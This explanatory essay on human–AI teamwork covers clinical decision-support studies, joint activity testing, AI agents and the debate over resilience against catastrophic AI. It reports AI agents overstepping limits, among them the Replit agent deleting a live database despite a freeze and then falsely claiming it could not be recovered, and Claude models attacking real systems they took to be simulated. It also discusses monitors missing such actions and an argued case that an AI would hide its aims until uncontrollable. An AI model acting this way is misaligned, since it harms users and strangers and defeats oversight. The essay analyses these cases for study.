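In June 2025, Woods published a much larger experiment with Dane Morey and Michael Rayo of Ohio State University. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers varied what the AI added:

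- nothing
- a percentage prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- notes highlighting the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the notes

The AI's predictions were good for some patients and badly misleading for others, and the three researchers examined how performance changed across this range instead of just averaging the results. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they reported that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

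These percentages describe how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose, with invented ratings, that people without AI give emergencies a 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 percent loss removes it, and a 120 percent loss reverses it, so people worry slightly more about patients who are not in danger.

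The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, so in principle each could have covered for the other's weaknesses. But participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and they misjudged patients they would probably have assessed correctly by themselves.

Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo thought the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, had overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Notes alone also helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, but both effects were smaller.

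Most participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how well experienced staff would resist bad advice. The participants also could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. Because the researchers deliberately included cases that were difficult for the AI, the results do not show how often an AI would mislead nurses on a real ward.

Results from real wards can be much better. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a warning system called CONCERN, which draws on signs that nurses are worried about a patient. Compared with patients who received usual care, those it monitored were about 25 percent more likely to be moved to intensive care, had shorter hospital stays, and had a 7.5 percent lower risk of sepsis. These averages are good evidence that the system helps overall, but they do not show what nurses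 do when it misses a patient.

### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods used a method called joint activity testing, which Rayo's laboratory has been developing since 2020. Testers collect cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it struggles and some where it fails. They compare how people perform with and without the AI at each level of difficulty. A steady decline in performance suggests that the person and the AI can stretch to handle harder cases together, while a sudden collapse is a sign of brittleness. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* lists a 2020 paper that presented the approach as a way to predict graceful extensibility.

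Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets out two proposed minimum requirements for using AI where mistakes can be deadly. The first is to test people and the AI together, and the second is to do so across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. A nurse judges 80 percent of patients correctly when working alone. She is right 95 percent of the time if the AI gives her correct advice, but only 40 percent of the time if its advice is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then her accuracy with advice is

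0.95*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*) = 0.40 + 0.55*a*

This equals 0.80 when *a* is about 0.73, so the advice helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 73 percent of the time.

| AI alone | Nurse alone | Nurse with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 94.5% |

With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the nurse makes 105 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 200. A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the system.

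But the average does not show which patients the mistakes affect. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients are emergencies, and the nurse working alone misses ten of them. If the AI's 100 errors are spread evenly, it misjudges five emergencies, and the nurse with its advice misses about five. If it instead misjudges 40 emergencies and 60 other patients, its accuracy is still 90 percent and hers is still 89.5 percent. She still makes about half as many mistakes in total as she would alone, but she misses about 24 emergencies instead of ten.

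In this example, helping the nurse recognize wrong advice could also improve the system. If a better display raised her accuracy after wrong advice from 40 to 60 percent, her overall accuracy would rise from 89.5 to 91.5 percent. To achieve the same result without the display, the AI's own accuracy would have to rise from 90 to almost 94 percent.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for designing such systems. An important principle in the laboratory's earlier list was that a machine should help people see where its model of the world is wrong, even when it cannot detect the error itself. Designers can often do this by displaying the assumptions behind the machine's advice. The flight-planning program, for example, could have warned pilots that it treated the forecast as certain.

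Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. Testers have to think of the difficult cases, so they can miss the same surprises the designers missed. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that no test before deployment can cover everything. They warn against simply patching each weakness a test reveals, and recommend helping people recognise and recover from failures nobody expected.

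### What happened to colonoscopy without AI

A test also measures people's abilities at one moment, and using AI may change them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was switched on.

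The researchers first compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

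The study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI, so it could not prove that AI makes doctors lose their skills, although many reports presented it as proof. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations nearly doubled, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned that other factors might have influenced the result.

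Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice is probably not the main reason. Bainbridge had warned that skills fade without use, but these doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before. Three months is a short time for specialists with decades of experience to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. If so, their performance might recover faster than a lost skill would, but the study did not test this.

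With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 22.4 percent without it in the same period. But 25.3 percent was no better than their rate before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that part of this gain could come from doctors doing worse than usual when the AI is off.

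This would also distort a test like the nursing example. If the nurse's accuracy without advice fell from 80 to 74 percent, the AI would need to be right only 62 percent of the time to seem helpful. To avoid this, a hospital should measure its staff's accuracy before it introduces the AI and keep those results for later comparisons.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

In the nursing example, the nurse with advice from an AI that was right 90 percent of the time did slightly worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

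The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One experiment used an AI that was 73 percent accurate at two different tasks. People classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI's advice.

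Most of those AI systems were much simpler than current ones, so the researchers repeated the review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors probably remain.

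Comparing a person and an AI working together with whichever does better alone is a strict test, because the researchers picked the better one after seeing the scores. A hospital would have to predict whether its nurses or its AI would do better. Still, as AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and in the 2024 review, adding a person hurt performance most on tasks where the AI did better alone.

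### Whether an accurate AI should work alone

This evidence supports a serious objection to keeping people involved. If the AI is better than the person, and the person often cannot tell when it is wrong, asking for human approval may only add mistakes. In the nursing example, that happens once the AI is right more than about 89 percent of the time.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that an AI's measured accuracy comes mostly from familiar cases, while people are there to handle the unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and that the AI is right on 97 percent of familiar cases but only 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the nurse, working alone, is right on 80 percent of each kind and responds to advice as before.

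| Who decides | Mistakes in 9,900 familiar cases | Mistakes in 100 unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 297 | 70 | 367 |
| Nurse with AI advice | 658 | 44 | 702 |
| AI for familiar cases, nurse without advice for unfamiliar ones | 297 | 20 | 317 |

The nurse with advice prevents about 26 mistakes in unfamiliar cases but adds about 361 in familiar ones. Involving her this way is worthwhile only if a mistake in an unfamiliar case does at least about 14 times as much harm as one in a familiar case. That may be true in a nuclear plant, where one unfamiliar event can destroy the reactor, but it is much less likely for routine X-rays. The argument from rare cases is sound in principle, but applying it requires estimating how common those cases are and how much damage they do.

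The nursing study only partly supports this reply. Participants knew things the AI missed, but they often failed to use that knowledge once they saw a misleading prediction. A hospital that keeps nurses involved for their independent judgement should let them form it before they see the AI's prediction.

Dividing the work, as in the last row of the table, does better than either alternative. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. Dividing the work this way requires something to recognise the unfamiliar cases, and a brittle system is often bad at this. If the AI recognised only half of them, the total would be 342 mistakes, still fewer than the AI would make alone. But this advantage would disappear if the AI also passed on about 150 familiar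 cases by mistake.

The nurse would also see only about one case in 100, which is very little practice for the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge had suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time each shift. If the nurse did the same with familiar cases, she would make about 17 more mistakes per 100 cases than the AI. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would avoid that harm. If the AI had got some of those cases wrong, the hospital could also check whether she still notices its mistakes.

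## AI agents that act through software, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent carries out its own decisions, unlike an AI adviser, whose answer a nurse can reject. A language model receives a task and writes a command, such as one to edit a file or search a database. Other software runs the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This loop continues until the model stops or somebody stops it.

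Programmers were the first to use agents heavily. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

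### Requirements for a machine teammate

Two decades before these agents existed, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) described two properties that people need from automated systems and that designers have to build in from the beginning. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

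A third requirement is predictability. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argued that people can work together only if each can anticipate what the others will do. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) applied this reasoning to machines. It noted that partners rarely state their agreement to work together and rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still keeping to it.

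Agents seem to do very well on observability. Users can ask an agent what it is doing, get a fluent answer, and redirect it in ordinary words, whereas the pilots Earl Wiener studied could not ask their flight computer what it was doing. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic cautioned that it may not stop at the right moments.

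The weakness is that an agent's explanation may not match whatever produced the action. The model generates it in the same way as any other text. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that a model can notice that a problem has no solution and still report having solved it. A pilot who knew what the cryptic mode label on a 747 meant could rely on it, because the label was accurate. An agent's explanation is easy to understand but sometimes false, and even a user who knows the system well may have no way to tell.

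Agents probably do worst on predictability. An autopilot in a given state always responds to the same input in the same way, whereas a language model can handle the same request differently each time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter test, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

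These figures do not show how often a model fails in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. They also tested single answers rather than agents, and 73 percent of the errors came from misreading images, which matters less for an agent working with text. The gap still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model after a trial run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, two models had first-run scores too close to separate with confidence. Across three runs, one solved all 25 problems of a certain difficulty every time, while the other did so for only 16 of them.

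### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. He told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

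According to Fortune (2025), the agent's response to questioning described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" after its database queries came back empty. The model produced this explanation afterwards, when its user demanded one, and had just given him false information about recovery, yet many retellings treat the explanation as the cause. Empty results may well have set off the deletion, but a log of the agent's commands would be much better evidence.

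The freeze was a failure of directability because it existed only as a request in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's software blocked commands that violated it. Lemkin also had not realised that the test and live versions of his app shared one database. A command to clear test data would have been harmless if each version had had its own database, so the accident somewhat resembles a mode error.

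Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable and should never be possible." According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which might explain its false statement about recovery. However, The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already described how to undo changes, including changes to a database. Lemkin could have read the guide, but he believed the agent. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

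Replit responded by separating test and live databases automatically, improving its recovery tools, and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most convincing measure because, like Leveson's hospital connectors that do not fit each other, it works whether or not anyone follows instructions. SaaStr noted that the changes still would not enforce a freeze. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on one plan get only seven days of history for a live database, so they would have to notice a bad deletion within a week to undo it.

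### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, two months after the DynamoDB outage, Amazon had a much smaller failure in AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that it lasted 13 hours. According to The Standard's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon has not published its internal report on the failure.

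Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." A role, or set of permissions, was too broad, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a command typed by hand. It added that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, according to The Decoder.

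The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both involve an AI tool and overly broad permissions, but they disagree about which to call the cause. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which gave it more access than expected. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, in this case an agent did.

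Researchers who study joint cognitive systems would attribute the deletion to both the permissions that made it possible and the agent's decision to carry it out. Woods had warned in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015) that autonomy creates gaps between responsibility and authority. At Amazon, the engineer remained responsible for a system that Kiro had the authority to delete.

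To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would also have to compare how often agents and engineers make destructive changes when doing similar work, and it has not published those rates. Suppose an engineer with excessive permissions deletes a live system once in 100,000 changes, and an agent does so once in 10,000. Either could cause the outage, but each change would be ten times as likely to cause one if an agent made it. If the agents also made five times as many changes, outages would become 50 times as frequent. Permissions that had been harmless for years could then start causing failures without anyone altering them.

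### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Some agents have misunderstood where they were. During security tests, Anthropic told several Claude models in their prompts that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July 2026, and at first suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it revised this account, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone.

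The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, could apparently distinguish real systems from simulated ones under other conditions. Anthropic showed the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it, and the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified signs of a real system in about 1 percent of cases. It treated 72 percent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

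That comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked directly and had not seen the earlier statement that there was no internet access, which gave the model good reason to expect a simulation. The change in the model's answers during the incident is better evidence. The investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15 percent, even though the evidence that the network was real had kept growing.

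A model that dismisses each contrary clue separately can hold a false belief indefinitely, even though dismissing a single clue is reasonable when there is strong reason to believe otherwise. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it finds is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue raises the chance that its surroundings are real to only 2 percent, but seven independent clues raise it to 56 percent, and ten to 91 percent. A model that weighs each new clue against its original 99 percent, and then disregards it, will never get past 2 percent. Mythos 5 sometimes did worse by taking signs of a real network as proof of an elaborate simulation.

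A small chance of harming strangers is also reason enough for a model to stop and check, even if it doubts that its target is real. When Mythos 5 conceded that harm was possible, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or did less in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 percent when challenged. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from carrying out its original plan.

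At Three Mile Island, the useful idea may have come from someone who had just arrived. Claude models on long tasks sometimes replace the record of their earlier work with a summary, but this may not give them a similar fresh start, because the summary can evidently pass on a mistaken belief along with the facts. After Mythos 5 first summarized its work, its acknowledgement of possible harm fell almost to zero, and after the second time it rose to about 40 percent.

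A different model, which Anthropic used only for research, did spend a long time testing whether the network was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped immediately. But when the investigators reran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on, so its recovery may have been luck.

In a simulated version of such a test, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. This looks like progress, although the models said their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. Anthropic was also investigating its own products and relied on AI models to classify much of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

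### How people supervise agents

In early 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervised the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

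That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how well users were watching or how many mistakes they missed. A user who approves every action can correct the agent each time it asks, so a user who stops approving actions must interrupt more often to keep the same control.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which fits Bainbridge's argument that people are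 poor at sustained monitoring.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because interruptions make its agent slower to use. Outside the study, users approved 97 percent of requests, though most requests were probably harmless. They rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, but people seem more willing to judge one plan than a hundred separate commands.

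Adding the testers to the automatic check would have caught few additional dangerous commands. The check missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5 percent. They caught about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the check also caught. Six is a small number, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Perhaps some dangerous commands are hard for both people and the check to detect.

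Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Both arrangements have Bainbridge's problem of the sudden takeover, because the person will have stopped looking at the ordinary commands by then.

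### The arithmetic of recovery

Neither agents nor their supervisors catch every error, so the ability to repair errors afterwards matters a great deal. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting all of 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the agent, a person or another program catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

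More generally, if *p* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that someone or something repairs, the chance of completing *n* steps with no lasting error is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent, this gives:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

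The agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to match the last column without any repairs. Building better ways to undo mistakes may be much easier than reducing errors that much.

Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8 percent of agents' actions. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would still have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. Most irreversible actions would be harmless, but they are the natural places for an agent to stop and ask a person.

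The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the chance of catching an error is always the same. Real errors may cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose that nine tasks in ten involve no errors, while in the tenth the agent gets one step in ten wrong. The average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but 90 percent of 100-step tasks succeed without any repairs. Repairing nine errors in ten raises this only to about 94 percent. In that case, the formula would underestimate the agent's success rate and overstate the value of recovery.

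An estimate of an agent's reliability is too optimistic if it treats errors and failures to repair them as independent when one mistaken belief causes both. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch. The model stopped its harmful actions 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. If an agent made errors on 1 percent of steps and its chance of repairing each one fell from 90 to 40 percent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired error would fall from 90 to 55 percent.

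A second program can help only if it does not repeat the agent's mistake. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it, too, to classify the systems as simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. Developers could also show a monitor the raw results without the agent's interpretation, as the investigators did with the separate copies of Mythos 5. That would be practical only if the monitor rarely mistook a simulation for the real internet, because engineers will eventually switch off a monitor that constantly raises false alarms.

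## The dispute over resilience as a defence against catastrophic AI, 2018 to 2026

Airlines, hospitals and internet companies improved by studying failures that most people survived, and some AI researchers want society to prepare for AI failures in the same way. Others fear that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a failure that leaves nobody able to repair the damage or learn from it.

### What AI researchers borrowed from safety science

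In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied the Berkeley research on aircraft carriers to AI. He argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together form a high-reliability organisation. Such organisations search constantly for new ways to fail, keep several explanations of an event open, and always have a few people who know what the system is doing. They also practise improvising and let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. They treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, unlike NASA's managers before the loss of Columbia.

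Dietterich wanted designers to build some of these habits into the machine, for example by combining different models so that one model's error does less damage. He also thought that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms, an error rate of about 91 percent of all alarms. Staff at such events could check each alarm before anyone acted on it, but an officer using face recognition in a body camera could not do this while confronting someone who may be armed.

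His last recommendation was that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and halt operations if it detects them. This is harder to defend, because researchers still disagree about how to recognise complacency, and because the arrangement makes people's safety depend on the AI they are supposed to be checking.

Later writers extended the idea to AI agents, as in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025). But a carrier crew is reliable partly because its members notice different things, while agents running on the same model may have the same blind spots.

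In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe drew on Nancy Leveson's work instead. He turned seven of her lessons into advice for AI, the first being that engineers cannot make an AI system safe by improving the model alone. In Leveson's approach, whoever controls a process needs safety goals, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a good model of how it works.

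Dobbe used these conditions to examine a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of automated risk classification. The system relied on illegitimate information about the families. It had no model of what a false accusation would do to them, and nothing in the process protected them from one. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but those it did accuse would still have needed a proper way to contest the decision.

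Dobbe recommended giving people more than one way to keep a system safe, letting them act in small steps, and making errors visible while they can still be reversed. He warned that the methods would be hard to apply to AI because it is so flexible. An engineer can list the dangerous states of a chemical plant much more easily than those of a model that people use for almost anything.

Researchers who apply complex systems theory to AI similarly argue that pressure to release products quickly, a small safety budget or a series of false alarms in an AI laboratory can make accidents more likely without directly causing any particular one. They also advise spreading safety research over several approaches, since nobody knows which problems will matter most. This makes sense if each approach helps a little by itself, but less so if a method protects nobody until it is complete, because a field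 that divides its effort might finish none of them.

### The case for societal resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considered whole societies instead of single organisations. Governments and companies mostly try to control which AI systems exist and who can use them, but this gets harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that. The paper therefore called for more work on adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI capabilities that people already have.

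Adaptation can prevent a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make this harder by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, misleading documents the company has planted among the real ones can make the stolen files less useful.

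Bernardi and colleagues applied the same scheme to institutions that gradually hand important decisions over to AI. Regulators could keep AI out of some decisions until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for others, and remove harmful AI decision-makers. Removal depends on people still having the power to do it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledged that AI could create problems faster than institutions respond, and that some damage might be permanent.

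They called a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether the responses worked. This is close to what resilience engineers mean by adaptive capacity.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made resilience their main policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a persuasive email looks much the same whether its purpose is marketing or fraud. They concluded that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, web browsers, or checks on orders for biological materials. They expected these defences to help against misaligned AI too, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

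Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether each resilience policy would still help if they were wrong about AI. Early-warning systems, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help in any case. Releasing powerful models openly gives defenders better tools and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommended pursuing policies with this kind of risk cautiously and being ready to change course. That would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

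Kapoor and Narayanan returned to resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), using an example from computer security. When self-spreading programs began to damage computers across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster, and paid people to report weaknesses. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan also explained that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, several agencies, hospitals and power companies to work together, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

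By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still thought that people and organisations would change more slowly than the technology, and that this would set the pace of its effects on society. They called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and founded a research organisation, STABL, to work on it and other questions.

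There is little evidence about how well these measures would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described current efforts as uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposed ways to measure how well a society could cope, but any such metric would still have to predict how societies fare in real emergencies. Many of the proposals also provide what David Woods called robustness, because they strengthen defences against dangers already identified. Better email filters, for example, do not necessarily make a hospital better at handling a surprise.

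The history of computer security is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but it is a history of frequent attacks from which people recovered. They also argued that markets punish unsafe companies. Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit and Cruise was due to shut down, while the more cautious Waymo led the field, but this is a very small sample. Their own counterexample was social media, where people find it hard to trace harm to a particular product. Customers and regulators can punish a company only if they know what it did and survive the harm.

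### The objection from irreversible failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, gave the main statement of the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans. A *Book Review* on the website GreaterWrong explained that the title's claim is about an AI built with something close to current techniques, in something like present circumstances. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, says the title does not express complete certainty, but calls human extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

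Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably end up with aims nobody intended. Developers train a model until it behaves well instead of writing its aims into it directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Almost any large aim requires energy and materials, so they expect such an AI to consume the Earth's resources and wipe out humanity in the process, even if it has no hostility towards people.

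An AI that understood its situation would also have a reason to hide its aims. Misbehaving while people could still switch it off or retrain it would defeat those aims, so it would cooperate until they no longer could. Every test before that point would therefore be run under different conditions from those in which it would misbehave.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had earlier called the moment when those conditions change the "first critical try". He expected that scientists could solve the problem with a century of work and as many attempts as they needed. Surviving their mistakes would give them time to find simple solutions, which can take decades. His example was a component of neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a complicated and fragile mathematical function, until they discovered that a much simpler one worked far better.

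Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overpowering humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

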